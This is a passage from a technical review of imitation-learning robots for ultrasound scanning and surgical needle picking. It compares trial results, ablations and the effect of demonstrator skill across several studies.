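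The first term continues the demonstrator's movement. The second pulls the displaced pose back towards the demonstration, with a strength set by $k$, which is 1 in this system. Suppose the demonstrator slid the probe 16 mm up the body during the half-second stretch, and the program displaces it 1 mm to the left. The target velocity is then 16 mm up and 1 mm to the right per half second. To act, the robot adds one sixteenth of the predicted velocity to its pose, predicts again, and repeats. With these settings, the eight steps it executes would reduce a displacement to about 60% of its original size.

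This addresses only part of the compounding-error problem. The program displaces the pose but leaves the ultrasound image, camera picture and force unchanged from the undisturbed scan. The policy therefore learns the direction back to the path without any images of the kidney from the displaced position. This is weaker than the remedy described in the previous section, which is to disturb a real expert and record the recovery. The displacements are also small, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a rescaled axis. If one unit on that axis stood for 50 mm, the standard deviation would be 0.5 mm.

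In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the pull towards the demonstration raised average success from 53.2% to 78.0% on a task that involves placing a square nut on a rod. Bi and colleagues did not test their system without this pull, so its contribution to the ultrasound results is unknown.

Like other generative policies, this one can represent several techniques in its training data. But Bi and colleagues start each calculation from the measured pose and add no noise, so the robot does not choose between techniques at random. Jiang and colleagues warn that their method matches the demonstrated poses at each moment but not necessarily whole paths, so where two demonstrations cross, the policy can join the beginning of one to the end of the other. They argue that this is usually harmless in slow tasks and can even be useful. In a scan, though, it could cause trouble if a sonographer's later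 movement only works after their own earlier one.

### Stopping, and the limits on movement

An earlier robot shows why stopping needs separate treatment. In *Learning Robotic Ultrasound Scanning Skills via Human Demonstrations and Guided Explorations* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a cloned policy moved the probe across a kidney phantom in the right direction but overshot the target view and lost it. Further training, in which a person suggested better movements, largely fixed the problem.

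Bi and colleagues give their policy a separate output that estimates the probability that the scan has reached its target. This output uses the images and poses but not the force. When the estimate stays at 0.5 or above for a set number of consecutive updates, the robot stops and holds its position.

A threshold of 0.5 sounds like "more likely than not", but the training changes its meaning. Frames in which the scan is finished are rare, so the program gives them five times the normal weight. If the true probability of being finished is $q$, the output $p$ that minimises the weighted loss is

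$$p = \frac{5q}{5q + (1 - q)}$$

This reaches 0.5 when $q = 1/6$. A well-trained output would therefore count towards stopping once the chance of being finished, as estimated from the training data, reached about 17%. But the robot needs several such updates in a row before it stops, which makes it more cautious. How readily it stops depends on an engineer's settings as well as the annotator's marks.

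The software also smooths the commands and limits how far the probe can shift or turn in one step. This prevents sudden jumps, but many small steps towards a bone can still build up a large force. Bi and colleagues don't give the step limits and report no ceiling on contact force, but in their trials the participant held an emergency-stop button. Jeong and colleagues' robot, which scans a phantom, has an independent program that blocks commands to press harder above 4.5 N and withdraws the probe at 5 N. They tested it by swelling the phantom's surface with a syringe while the robot held 4 N. The force passed 5 N in four of five injections, and each time withdrawing the probe brought it back below 4.5 N within 1.4 seconds.

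### Trials on new participants

The training data consisted of 294 demonstrations on healthy volunteers. The kidney task had 69 demonstrations, the gallbladder 60 and the liver 82, with five volunteers for each. The radial artery task had 83, with two volunteers. The team then tested the policy on 16 people who had not taken part in the recordings, making 50 attempts at each task.

For comparison, they further trained a general-purpose robot model called π0 on the same demonstrations and also gave it 50 attempts per task. According to *π0* (2024), which introduced the model, its original training covered 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, plus a public dataset from 22 robots.

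An abdominal attempt succeeded if the robot acquired an acceptable view of the target, and an artery scan succeeded if it tracked the vessel over at least 95% of the route. The robot did not have to stop by itself to succeed. Bi and colleagues report stopping as a percentage of successful attempts, so the table below also shows the percentage of all 50 attempts in which the robot both succeeded and stopped by itself.

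| Task | Policy | Success | Success and unaided stop | Image quality | Mean peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Bi and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 3.47 of 5 | 4.3 N |
| Kidney | π0 | 86% | 20% | 2.78 of 5 | 7.2 N |
| Gallbladder | Bi and colleagues | 94% | 88% | 3.97 of 5 | 3.3 N |
| Gallbladder | π0 | 52% | 10% | 2.19 of 5 | 4.4 N |
| Liver | Bi and colleagues | 88% | 84% | 3.78 of 5 | 3.8 N |
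| Liver | π0 | 58% | 10% | 2.64 of 5 | 4.7 N |
| Radial artery | Bi and colleagues | 94% | 94% | visible in 99.6% of frames | 4.4 N |
| Radial artery | π0 | 70% | 20% | visible in 65.9% of frames | 2.9 N |

The new policy clearly did better on the gallbladder, liver and artery. On the kidney, the difference between 48 and 43 successes could be due to chance, even if the attempts were independent. They probably weren't, because 50 attempts came from 16 people, about three each.

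π0 is also a rather weak opponent for medical work. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, describe a suturing benchmark on which π0 and other general-purpose models did much worse than a policy trained from scratch on the benchmark's own data. The large gap in stopping has a simpler explanation. π0 has no separate stop output, so it could only finish by ceasing to move.

Six physicians rated the same 180 abdominal images from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which policy had produced each one. The two policies made 300 abdominal attempts in total, but Bi and colleagues do not explain how they chose the images or whether any came from failed attempts. If some did, π0's low ratings partly reflect the same failures as its low success rate. A separate program picked the best frame from each scan, so the rated image may not show the view where the robot stopped.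 The physicians did not rate the demonstrators' own images on the same scale, so it is unclear whether the robot scans better or worse than the people it learned from.

The averages for force and time cover only successful attempts, which for π0 on the gallbladder were 26 of 50. If the robot pressed hard and never found the organ, the attempt would lower the success rate but not affect the reported force. Excluding failures may not change the comparison much for the new policy, which failed only two to six times per task. It matters more for safety, because the failed attempts may include the unsafe ones.

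### What each input contributes

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Bi and colleagues retrained the policy several times, changing one element each time, and tested each version on the kidney (30 attempts) and the radial artery (10 or 20 attempts). Without the camera on the probe, success fell from 96% to 76.7% on the kidney and from 94% to 65% on the artery. The artery stayed visible in 90.5% of frames, so the policy could still follow it. The policy was less reliable at detecting the end of the route, presumably because it no longer had images of the arm's shape.

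The choice of reference point mattered just as much. A version that used positions in the robot's own frame succeeded in 76.7% of kidney scans. When the team turned the set-up by 45 degrees, that fell to 70%, while the landmark-based version still succeeded in 93.3%. When they turned the set-up by 90 degrees for the artery scans, the robot-frame version failed all ten attempts. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence for a particular design choice, because both versions learned from the same demonstrated movements. The robot-frame version and the version without the camera both did worse than π0 on the kidney, so the new policy's advantage seems to depend heavily on the information it receives.

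Removing the force input had a smaller effect on success, which fell to 86.7% on the kidney and 90% on the artery. With so few attempts, either drop could be due to chance. But in the kidney scans, the mean peak force rose from 4.3 to 5.8 N and the standard deviation from 2.0 to 5.5 N, which means the robot pressed much harder in a few scans than in the rest.

The team also moved the device to a second make of robot arm and ran the same policies without retraining. On five new participants, the success rate was 100% for the kidney, 86.7% for the gallbladder, 93.3% for the liver and 83.3% for the artery. The second arm was slower, taking 12.7 seconds to find the kidney instead of 5.7. Bi and colleagues attribute the slower speed mainly to the arm's low-level controller.

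In *Hardware-Agnostic Imitation Learning Method for Autonomous Ultrasound Scanning Addressing Physical Deployment Discrepancies*, a physician used teleoperation to give 180 kidney demonstrations on a single 24-year-old man. The robot then succeeded in 92% of scans, and in 84% on a second robot arm. Its target contact force was 12 N, nearly three times the mean peak in Bi and colleagues' kidney trials, although the two systems found the kidney about equally often.

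### Setting the probe down

In all the trials so far, a person placed the probe on the starting point by hand. Bi and colleagues tested automatic placement separately, with 30 attempts per task. For the abdominal scans, a camera photographed the whole body, and a program estimated the skeleton from the photo to locate the landmark. A depth camera measured the landmark's position in space, and the robot brought the probe in at right angles to the skin. Success rates hardly changed, at 100% for the kidney, 93.3% for the gallbladder and 90% for both the liver and the artery. With automatic placement, an abdominal scan took nearly two minutes in total.

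Mean peak force rose, though, from 4.3 to 10.2 N for the kidney, from 3.3 to 7.0 N for the gallbladder and from 4.4 to 8.2 N for the artery. Bi and colleagues attribute the kidney figure to the first contact, which is over a bony part of the vertebra with little soft tissue to absorb the force. The trimming had removed this part of the scan from the demonstrations.

The average also doesn't show how hard the hardest contacts were. The kidney peaks had a mean of 10.2 N and a standard deviation of 6.2 N, so at least one of them was about $(10.2^2 + 6.2^2)/10.2 \approx 14$ N or more. This follows because the largest number in any set of positive numbers is at least the mean of their squares divided by their mean.

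Bi and colleagues cite *A pilot study to precisely quantify forces applied by sonographers while scanning* (Dhyani, Roll and colleagues, 2017), in which twelve sonographers made 47 abdominal examinations of healthy volunteers. The maximum force averaged 17.4 N on people of normal weight and 25.3 N on heavier people. The robot's average peak force is well below both. But the sonographers were doing routine abdominal examinations, and a force that is comfortable on soft tissue may hurt over a vertebra.

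### One demonstrator or several

Bi and colleagues refer to experts without giving their number or qualifications, so readers can't tell whether the policy copied one person's habits or combined several people's. The success rates show that the recordings were good enough to train the policy to find these views in most healthy people, but not whether better sonographers would have produced a better robot.

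In Dhyani and colleagues' study, sonographers with more than five years' experience pressed with 8.2 N on average and the others with 8.1 N. In each group, the lowest force was between 5 and 6 N and the highest was 10 N. Even if two robots learned from sonographers with similar experience, one could therefore learn to press nearly twice as hard as the other.

Earlier freehand work at Wuhan University in China was clearer about who did the scanning. For *Learning Ultrasound Scanning Skills from Human Demonstrations* (2021), Deng, Lei and colleagues used a sensor-equipped probe holder to record a sonographer scanning the left kidneys of five volunteers. Three sonographers labelled only 37.8% of the recorded images as good enough. Most of the recording therefore showed a skilled person searching for a good view, and plain behaviour cloning would copy that searching as readily as the scanning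 that produced good views.

In the group's larger study, *Learning Autonomous Ultrasound via Latent Task Representation and Robotic Skills Adaptation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a professional sonographer scanned 24 volunteers five times each. The volunteers were 19 to 67 years old and ranged from underweight to overweight. The 120 scans lasted 40 to 80 seconds each and produced 53,571 samples, each containing an image and the probe's orientation and force. The dataset covers far more bodies than Bi and colleagues' five per abdominal task, but apparently only one person's way of scanning.

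The team tested the model against held-out recordings, without having a robot scan anyone. On average across the tests, its predictions differed from the sonographer's probe angle by about 21 degrees and from the force by 1.2 N. A change of a few degrees can be enough to lose sight of the kidney, but the 21-degree error does not show how often a robot would have succeeded, because the sonographer might have reached the same view by another route or a moment later.

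Jeong and colleagues also recorded a single operator, but they copied much less of what the operator did. They used 268 short freehand sessions to measure how the operator reacted when the target drifted sideways in the image. When the target was far off centre, about 92% of the operator's moves turned the probe the right way to bring it back. When it was nearly central, the direction was close to chance. The robot's hand-written controller takes only three things from the recordings: which way to rotate the probe, about which axis, and how far off centre the target must be before the robot reacts (about 8 mm). In seven paired trials on a bladder phantom, the controller found and held the view every time, while a probe held still did so once.

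The demonstrator's influence is easy to trace in this design. An operator who tolerated an off-centre image for longer would have produced a threshold above 8 mm, and an engineer could see and change that number. In Bi and colleagues' policy, the same habit would be spread across the weights of a neural network.

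## Carotid scanning learned from large sets of expert demonstrations

Bi and colleagues trained their abdominal policy on 60 to 82 recordings per task, but robots for the carotid artery have learned from more. The artery lies close to the skin and the examination follows a set order, so a sonographer can record many scans in a day. Two systems from overlapping groups at Tsinghua University in Beijing, UltraBot and UltraDP, each learned from hundreds of thousands of recorded moments. A larger set of expert recordings could show the robot a wider range of necks or average out more of the experts' mistakes. It might also only make the robot copy one team's way of scanning more exactly.

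### UltraBot picks from a menu of movements

Haojun Jiang, who led the UltraBot project, and colleagues published it in *Towards Expert-level Autonomous Carotid Ultrasonography with Large-scale Learning-based Robotic System* (2025). *RAG-RUSS* (Huang, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that UltraBot's training data contained 247,000 pairs of an image and an expert's action. *Beyond hospital reach* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts steered the robot remotely.

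In *UltraHiT*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reused about a third of these pairs, taken from 233 scans of 81 people, for a later robot. They describe the demonstrators as sonographers with more than ten years' experience but don't say how many there were.

UltraBot's policy receives only the current ultrasound image. Bi and colleagues write that it outputs either one of several fixed probe movements or a command to start the next stage of the examination. Huang and colleagues divide a similar examination into eight stages. The probe moves up the neck to the fork in the artery, then back down slightly, and then turns to show the artery lengthwise.

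A fixed menu of movements changes what the robot can pick up from its teachers. Wang and colleagues' robot has a menu of twelve, a shift and a turn in either direction for each of three axes. They train it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among categories. If $p(a \mid o)$ is the share of demonstrators' frames with action $a$ in situation $o$, the expected loss there is

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid o)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

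The training loss is smallest when the policy gives each movement a probability equal to its share of the data. The robot then makes the most probable movement, which amounts to a majority vote, as in the chess networks. If 55% of the frames tilt the probe one way around an obstruction and 45% tilt it the other way, the robot always tilts it the first way. Limiting the robot to a menu of movements also discards information about how far and how fast each sonographer liked to move. The robot can still learn the order in which they tried corrections and the point at which they considered a stage finished.

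However, voting on one image at a time can easily leave the robot alternating between opposite movements. Wang and colleagues often saw this when they tested a single-image policy of UltraBot's type for comparison with their own design, and some of these scans reached the 180-second limit. For example, if most frames that look like image A are followed by a tilt to the left, which leads to image B, and most frames that look like B are followed by a tilt to the right, a policy with no record of its last move will go back and forth until something else changes the image.

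### Why UltraDP needed a rule for centring the artery

UltraDP learned from two certified sonographers, who guided the robot arm along the necks of 21 volunteers. They made 210 scans, ten per volunteer, with position and posture varying slightly between scans. The recordings contain 460,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as UltraBot's.

Chen and colleagues add to these recordings by augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training data. They apply several random transformations to each recorded path in space. If a transformation shifts or turns a whole path at once, the movements from one moment to the next stay the same and the images still match them, as if the same volunteer were lying somewhere else. This is useful because UltraDP works with positions in the robot's own frame, which did badly in Bi and colleagues' trials when the set-up was turned. But this kind of augmentation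 does not add data from new necks or images of an artery away from the centre.

Keeping the artery in the middle of the picture makes it easier to find in a lengthwise view afterwards. Chen and colleagues' experts always kept it there, so their recordings contained no off-centre images. The team judged that a diffusion policy would have great difficulty learning to re-centre the artery from such data, which is the weakness of flawless demonstrations described earlier.

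They could have recorded extra scans that began off-centre, or disturbed the sonographers and recorded the recoveries. Instead they wrote a rule. First they trained a small network on 6,000 labelled images to report whether the artery is visible and how far across the image it lies. On a flat (linear) probe, sideways distance in the image corresponds directly to sideways distance on the skin:

$$\Delta y = s\,\Delta u$$

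where $\Delta u$ is a distance in pixels, $\Delta y$ the matching movement of the probe and $s$ a known property of the probe. If a pixel stood for 0.1 mm, an artery 30 pixels off-centre would need a 3 mm shift.

The rule enters while the diffusion policy is refining random noise into its next movement. At step $k$ the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise still in the action $a^k$, and the program removes some of it. Chen and colleagues add a further term, $g^k$:

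$$a^{k-1} = \alpha\left(a^k + \lambda g^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(o, a^k, k) + \text{fresh noise}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fixed settings, $g^k$ pushes the action towards centring the artery, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push. The final movement is therefore a compromise between imitating the sonographers and centring the artery. The push acts only while the robot is scanning, so an engineer can strengthen or remove it without retraining the network. The artery must be visible in the image for the push to work.

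### Twenty trials for each method

Chen and colleagues tested the robot on two men and two women who were not in the training data, scanning each person five times. A scan succeeded if it showed a clear, centred cross-section more than 60% of the time and the probe stopped when the robot detected the fork.

The researchers compared UltraDP with two other methods. Plain behaviour cloning learned from the same recordings and used the same low-level force controller. Visual servoing followed hand-written rules and learned no movements from the sonographers. Its settings, such as neck length, were averaged from measurements of the test volunteers. It used the same small network as UltraDP to centre the artery.

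| Method | Successful scans | Artery's mean distance from centre | Expert rating (0–10) | Mean rate of change in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraDP | 19 of 20 | 5.7 pixels | 7.11 | 0.187 N/s |
| Visual servoing | 17 of 20 | 6.5 pixels | 6.76 | 0.329 N/s |
| Behaviour cloning | 6 of 20 | 25.4 pixels | 6.14 | 0.189 N/s |

Behaviour cloning failed much as the theory of compounding error predicts. In the trial Chen and colleagues illustrate, the probe slid sideways, did not return to the artery and eventually left the neck.

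UltraDP differs from the cloned policy in two ways that could explain the improvement from 6 to 19. Its diffusion policy can represent several techniques, and it has the centring rule. Chen and colleagues did not test UltraDP without the rule, so the contribution of each is unknown. The visual servoing result suggests that centring accounts for much of the improvement. That method used the rule without any scanning demonstrations and came within two scans of UltraDP, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

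The demonstrations may have contributed more to gentleness. Under visual servoing, the probe pressed hard on one woman's collarbone at the start of a scan because the method's averaged settings did not fit her. Later the probe came off her neck, kept moving up and hit her jaw. On average, UltraDP's force changed a little over half as fast as visual servoing's.

Two of the measures may be unreliable. The network that steers UltraDP towards the artery also measured how well the artery was centred, so if it consistently placed the artery too far left, the robot would centre the wrong spot and still score well. The sonographers who rated the videos, without knowing which method had made them, gave behaviour cloning only about one point less than UltraDP, even though behaviour cloning had failed in 14 of 20 scans. Either they were lenient or they were rating something other than whether the robot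 completed the scan. Qin and colleagues distinguish a robot that can scan safely by itself from one whose images meet a clinical standard. These trials mostly test the first, because an image with the artery in the centre may still not be clear enough to show a small plaque.

The difference between removing one input and removing another was larger than in Bi and colleagues' abdominal trials. UltraDP succeeded in 8 of 20 scans without the probe's position, but in none without force and torque, often because the probe never made proper contact. One possible reason is the shortcut described earlier, in which a policy repeats the force it senses. In Chen and colleagues' training pairs, the force in the action is the same reading as the force in the observation, so only the later steps of a planned sequence require prediction. A policy that relied on copying would fail without the force reading,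 as UltraDP did, though the trial doesn't prove that this was the cause.

### A branch that the earlier recordings left out

The common carotid artery forks into the internal carotid, which supplies the brain, and a second branch, which supplies the face and scalp. The internal carotid lies deep, often winds, and varies in position from person to person. Doctors particularly want to see it lengthwise. Earlier robots, including UltraBot, had concentrated on the common carotid below the fork.

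Wang and colleagues could reuse UltraBot's recordings for reaching the fork, but they collected 164 new scans from 28 people for finding the internal carotid. Their robot, UltraHiT, normally follows a preset standard path, moving forward to the fork and then rotating clockwise until the vessel appears lengthwise. A network trained on the demonstrations uses the last few images and movements to detect when the anatomy departs from the standard. A second network then selects one of the twelve available corrections.

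In the comparison trials on five new volunteers, the standard path, designed for the typical neck, ended on a good view in 2 of 10 attempts. Adding a fixed search pattern, modelled on how sonographers search near the target, brought the probe across a good view in 4 of 10, but it still ended on one in only 2. Anatomy varied enough that the standard path was wrong for most of these people, and a search that didn't adapt to the individual helped little.

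The UltraBot-style single-image policy ended on a good view in 7 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 of 20 for UltraHiT. (The 95% success rate in the paper's abstract counts attempts in which the probe passed over a good view at any point.) With only the current image, UltraHiT's result fell to 10 of 20, so a good part of its advantage seems to come from its memory of the scan. That memory holds information about the patient's vessel that no single slice contains and that more training pairs of the old kind would not supply.

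The networks were also less accurate on held-out recordings of the new branch. The network that chooses corrections matched the sonographer's choice 90% of the time on the way to the fork and 75% beyond it. The training recordings came from 76 people for the first part and 25 for the second, so the drop could reflect a harder vessel, fewer examples of it, or both. Wang and colleagues also did not try UltraBot's original policy on the internal carotid without new recordings. Their results show that scanning this branch required information about the individual patient, but not how many more people's scans would have provided the same benefit.

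### Counting people instead of pairs

The number of image-action pairs is a poor measure of how much a robot can learn from them. UltraDP's scans take about 30 seconds each, so its 460,000 pairs amount to an hour and three-quarters of scanning. The pairs were recorded about 73 times a second, so neighbouring ones are almost identical.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. Suppose $N$ pairs come from people who contribute $M$ pairs each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two pairs from the same person. For estimating an average over people, the data are worth only

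$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. Take $\rho = 0.1$, an invented value. UltraDP's 460,000 pairs from 21 people are then worth about 210 independent ones. The part of UltraBot's data that Wang and colleagues reused has a fifth as many pairs, but they came from 81 people and are worth about 800. A policy learns more than an average, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, they suggest that UltraBot's dataset covers more anatomy than UltraDP's despite being smaller by the usual count.

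Work on surgery suggests the same. *HumynexSurg-1* (2026) presents a set of expert liposuction recordings and trains models on them to predict the position of the hand. Increasing the training set from 2 to 12 recordings from the same sessions did not steadily reduce the error on a new session, which stayed between 11 and 14 pixels. In a related test, adding one 2.6-minute recording from the new session cut the error on that session's other recording from 10.0 to 9.3 pixels. The test is tiny, but it separates the effect of more recordings from the effect of more variety, which the carotid trials do not.

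More demonstrations also can't make up for information the sensors don't pick up. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) used up to 160 demonstrations to train robots to follow a suture. Complete breakdowns became rarer with more demonstrations, but depth errors still occurred in 20–35% of attempts for every type of policy, apparently because the camera images showed too little about how far away the thin thread was.

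The best evidence on coverage in carotid scanning comes from a test that Chen and colleagues ran on recordings, without the robot. A sonographer who had made training scans also scanned new volunteers, and the team compared the policy's predictions with the sonographer's path. The policy's tracking error, its distance from that path, averaged 13.5 mm on the new volunteers and 10.4 mm on recordings from the training set. Since the sonographer was the same, the difference of about 3 mm is roughly how much unfamiliar necks add to the error. Training on scans of more people might reduce that difference. The other 10 mm is present even on familiar necks, so it must have another cause. Some of it may be harmless, if the policy chose an equally good path.

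The trials do not show how much random error the extra data averaged out, because Chen and colleagues trained only on their full set and Wang and colleagues did not report results for smaller sets. Chen and colleagues had ten scans of each volunteer, so they could have compared a policy trained on one scan per person with one trained on all ten. The volunteers and sonographers would have been the same for both, so any improvement from the larger set would have come mainly from averaging out differences between scans.

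The trials also do not show how closely a policy copies its own demonstrators. To test this, a sonographer outside the team would have to scan the same volunteers, so that the researchers could check whether the robot resembles its demonstrators more than it resembles other competent sonographers. Li, Xu and colleagues object that guiding a robot arm by hand and steering it remotely both differ from clinical scanning, so some of the habits in these recordings may come from the equipment.

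Huang and colleagues recorded three-dimensional ultrasound of 32 volunteers' necks and used a virtual probe to scan the recordings on a computer. Someone marked points along each artery, software moved the points to the middle of the vessel, and the probe followed the resulting path with small random deviations. The demonstrations therefore don't capture a sonographer's grip or timing, but the person who marked the points still decided what a proper scan looks like. The volunteers were healthy and averaged 28 years old, a narrow range for an examination aimed mainly at diseased arteries in older people.

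Most teams add patients much faster than they add demonstrators. *VA-Adapter* (2025), a study of heart scanning, used 1.31 million pairs from scans of 178 people, and two senior sonographers made all the recordings. By the formula above, again with $\rho = 0.1$, those pairs are equivalent to about 1,780 independent pairs for learning how hearts differ and 20 for learning how sonographers differ. If both sonographers always begin a correction with the same tilt, the data would not show whether the task requires that tilt or it is only their habit.

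## Needle picking taught by experts and by non-experts

Researchers can measure how much demonstrators' skill matters by keeping the task and the training method fixed and changing only the people who demonstrate. None of the ultrasound studies above did this, but Long, Wei and colleagues (2023) did in *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*. They studied a surgical training exercise in which a robot picks up a suture needle from a tray and carries it to a target point, using SurRoL, a simulator compatible with the research version of the da Vinci surgical robot.

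The experts were four medical students who had trained in robotic surgery and were fluent with the simulator. The non-experts were four engineering students with some hands-on experience of it. Each student steered the virtual instrument with a hand controller and gave 25 successful demonstrations, for a total of 100 per group. The team also collected 100 demonstrations from a script they wrote, which moves the instrument through a series of points towards its target. The needle and the target changed position each time, and an attempt could last up to 30 seconds (150 steps of 0.2 seconds).

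### Practice on top of imitation

The robot got a starting policy by cloning the demonstrations, then practised in the simulator. Long and colleagues took this method from *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019), where it was designed to let a policy improve beyond its demonstrations. The reward was −1 for every step in which the needle was 0.5 cm or more from the target, and 0 otherwise, so the robot scored best by getting the needle there quickly.

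During practice, a second network learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The program adjusts the policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_A}\left[Q(s, \pi(s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D_E}\left[\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

where $D_A$ holds the robot's own attempts and $D_E$ the demonstrations. The first term favours actions that lead to reward. The second is the behaviour cloning loss, which stays in force throughout.

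A simple case shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the best action in some state is $a^*$, the demonstrators' average action is $a_E$, and the expected reward falls by $c(a-a^*)^2$ as the robot departs from the best action. If the state is equally common in both sets of data, the sum is smallest at

$$a = \frac{c\,a^* + a_E}{c + 1}$$

With $c = 3$, the robot ends up three quarters of the way from the demonstrated action to the best one. It therefore mostly loses habits that greatly reduce the reward, but keeps those that reduce it only slightly. Pure cloning, where $c = 0$, keeps every habit in full. The demonstrations probably matter most early in practice, when the estimates of $Q$ are still poor.

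Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), from the same university, measured how much it helps to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning in *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Exploration for Task Automation of Surgical Robot*. They used 100 scripted demonstrations of the same exercise in an earlier version of the simulator. Cloning alone succeeded in 21% of attempts, and the combined method succeeded in 96%. Two reinforcement learning methods without demonstrations never succeeded in 100,000 steps of practice.

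### Who taught the robot best

Long and colleagues tested their policies after 50 epochs, which they regard as early in training, and after 100, when success rates had stopped rising. Each epoch is 40 practice attempts, so by epoch 50 the robot had made 2,000 attempts of its own, compared with the 100 demonstrations it had been given.

| Demonstrations from | Epochs | Success | Steps to complete | Path length |
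|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50 | 89.7% (±6.4) | 39.2 | 12.2 cm |
| Non-experts | 50 | 66.3% (±12.7) | 59.5 | 14.2 cm |
| Script | 50 | 43.2% (±21.9) | 101.8 | 15.0 cm |
| Experts | 100 | 99.3% (±0.1) | 15.0 | 11.6 cm |
| Non-experts | 100 | 86.7% (±2.4) | 21.4 | 12.6 cm |
| Script | 100 | 93.2% (±6.9) | 24.0 | 13.5 cm |

The experts' demonstrations produced the best policy on every measure at both stages. Practice reduced their lead over the non-experts from 23.4 percentage points to 12.6.

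The policy trained on the script's demonstrations gained 50 points in success between the two tests and finished ahead of the one trained on non-experts' demonstrations, though it still took slightly more steps and a longer path. The robot may have learned through practice what the script's demonstrations lacked, while the imitation term kept pulling it back to the non-experts' mistakes. Long and colleagues could have checked this by switching off the imitation term halfway through training. The 6.5-point lead may also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 3.7 points if the ± figures are standard deviations over the four training runs.

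The script's poor start is weak evidence about scripts in general. Huang and colleagues' needle-picking policy also learned from 100 scripted demonstrations by the combined method, and it reached 96% after a third as many practice steps as Long and colleagues' policy had taken by epoch 50. The two teams may have used different scripts, and Long and colleagues had changed the simulator's physics.

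Practice also made the movement faster. The experts' demonstrations took 113 steps on average, while the final policy trained on them took 15 over a path of about the same length. If each step lasts the same time in both, the needle's speed rose from roughly half a centimetre per second to nearly four. The reward penalises every extra step and doesn't account for tissue, so the robot had no reason to keep the slower pace of the demonstrations, although moving slowly may be part of the skill near a real patient.

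### What average length and duration missed

Long and colleagues kept the three sets of demonstrations similar in length "for fairness". The demonstrations averaged 113 steps and 12.1 cm of path for the experts, 117 steps and 12.5 cm for the non-experts, and 109 steps and 11.7 cm for the script. Surgical simulators commonly use these measures to assess trainees. The experts and non-experts were within 4% of each other on both measures, and the script did best, although the policy trained on its demonstrations was the worst at epoch 50.

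Long and colleagues do not explain how they got the averages so close. If they left out some of the slower non-expert recordings, the full difference between the groups would be larger than the one they measured. Groups with similar averages can also differ in how much their recordings vary. For example, a group that always takes 117 steps has the same mean as one that takes 80 half the time and 154 the other half.

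Another weakness of path length is that it depends heavily on where the object and the goal are, even when two people perform equally well (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026, *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*). In the needle exercise, both positions were random.

Smoothness might have distinguished the experts from the non-experts. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, analysed recordings of two non-medical tasks by operators with known skill grades, comparing only recordings of similar duration. The worse operator's recording had higher jerk (more abrupt changes in acceleration) about 90% of the time on both tasks. The worse operator's path was longer 89% of the time on one task but 43% on the other, compared with 50% expected by chance. The duration-matched sets were small, with 30 and 40 recordings. Long and colleagues stored every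 movement, so they could have calculated jerk, but they report only length and duration.

Another possible explanation is consistency between attempts. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had people steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Among those who saw the ordinary view of the hand, jerk varied between attempts by 24% of its mean for the four experts and 35% for the six novices. The researchers then trained policies by pure imitation on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. Calculated from the differences they report, the expert-taught policy placed the mug within 400 steps about 62% of the time, and the novice-taught policy about 48%. A robot can therefore learn more from experts' successes than from novices', even without practice of its own. But the experts also took shorter paths, so consistency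 may not be the reason.

### Trying again after a missed grasp

Long and colleagues watched videos of the policies at epoch 50 and noticed that the robots behaved differently after a failed grasp. In their example, the robot taught by a script missed the needle and never grasped it in the remaining steps. A robot taught by people also missed, but grasped the needle on a later try and completed the task.

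All the demonstrations were successful, but a student could fumble and still succeed by picking up the needle before time ran out. A recording of such an attempt includes an example of recovering from a miss, which flawless demonstrations lack. The script's recordings probably had no such examples, since the script moved straight to a known position.

The example is suggestive, but Long and colleagues do not count how often each policy missed or recovered, or how many of the students' recordings contained a missed grasp. They also saw policies taught by both groups of students recover, so re-grasping might help explain why people taught better than the script at first, but not why experts taught better than non-experts. By epoch 100, the script-taught policy succeeded 93% of the time, so it had either learned to recover through practice or rarely missed.

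A script can also demonstrate recovery. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take over a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside, from a surgeon's hand. All the demonstrations were scripted. In 500 of them, the arm went directly to the instrument. In another 1,000, the script knocked the arm off course and planned a new path from there. On a real robot with an artificial abdomen, adding these recoveries raised the rate of successful grasps from 78% to 90%, and the rate at which the tissue stayed properly held from 34% to 78%. Some of the gain may come from having three times as many demonstrations. Each trial allowed only one grasp, so the robot learned to correct its approach but did not learn to try again after a miss.

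A third option is to record recoveries from the robot's own mistakes. *FlowScope* (2026) trained a surgical robot on 557 demonstrations of needle pickup, let it attempt the task, and collected 341 corrections when it started to miss. This method resembles DAgger. The corrections cover the misses that this robot makes, which may differ from a student's.

### How far the comparison reaches

The four training runs make it unlikely that chance variation in training explains the experts' lead. At epoch 50, the 23.4-point gap is more than three times its standard error. But the runs reused the same recordings, so they don't show whether the gap would hold with eight different students. Each student supplied a quarter of their group's data, so one unusually good or bad demonstrator could have affected the result. Long and colleagues did not test for this by retraining the policy with each person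 left out.

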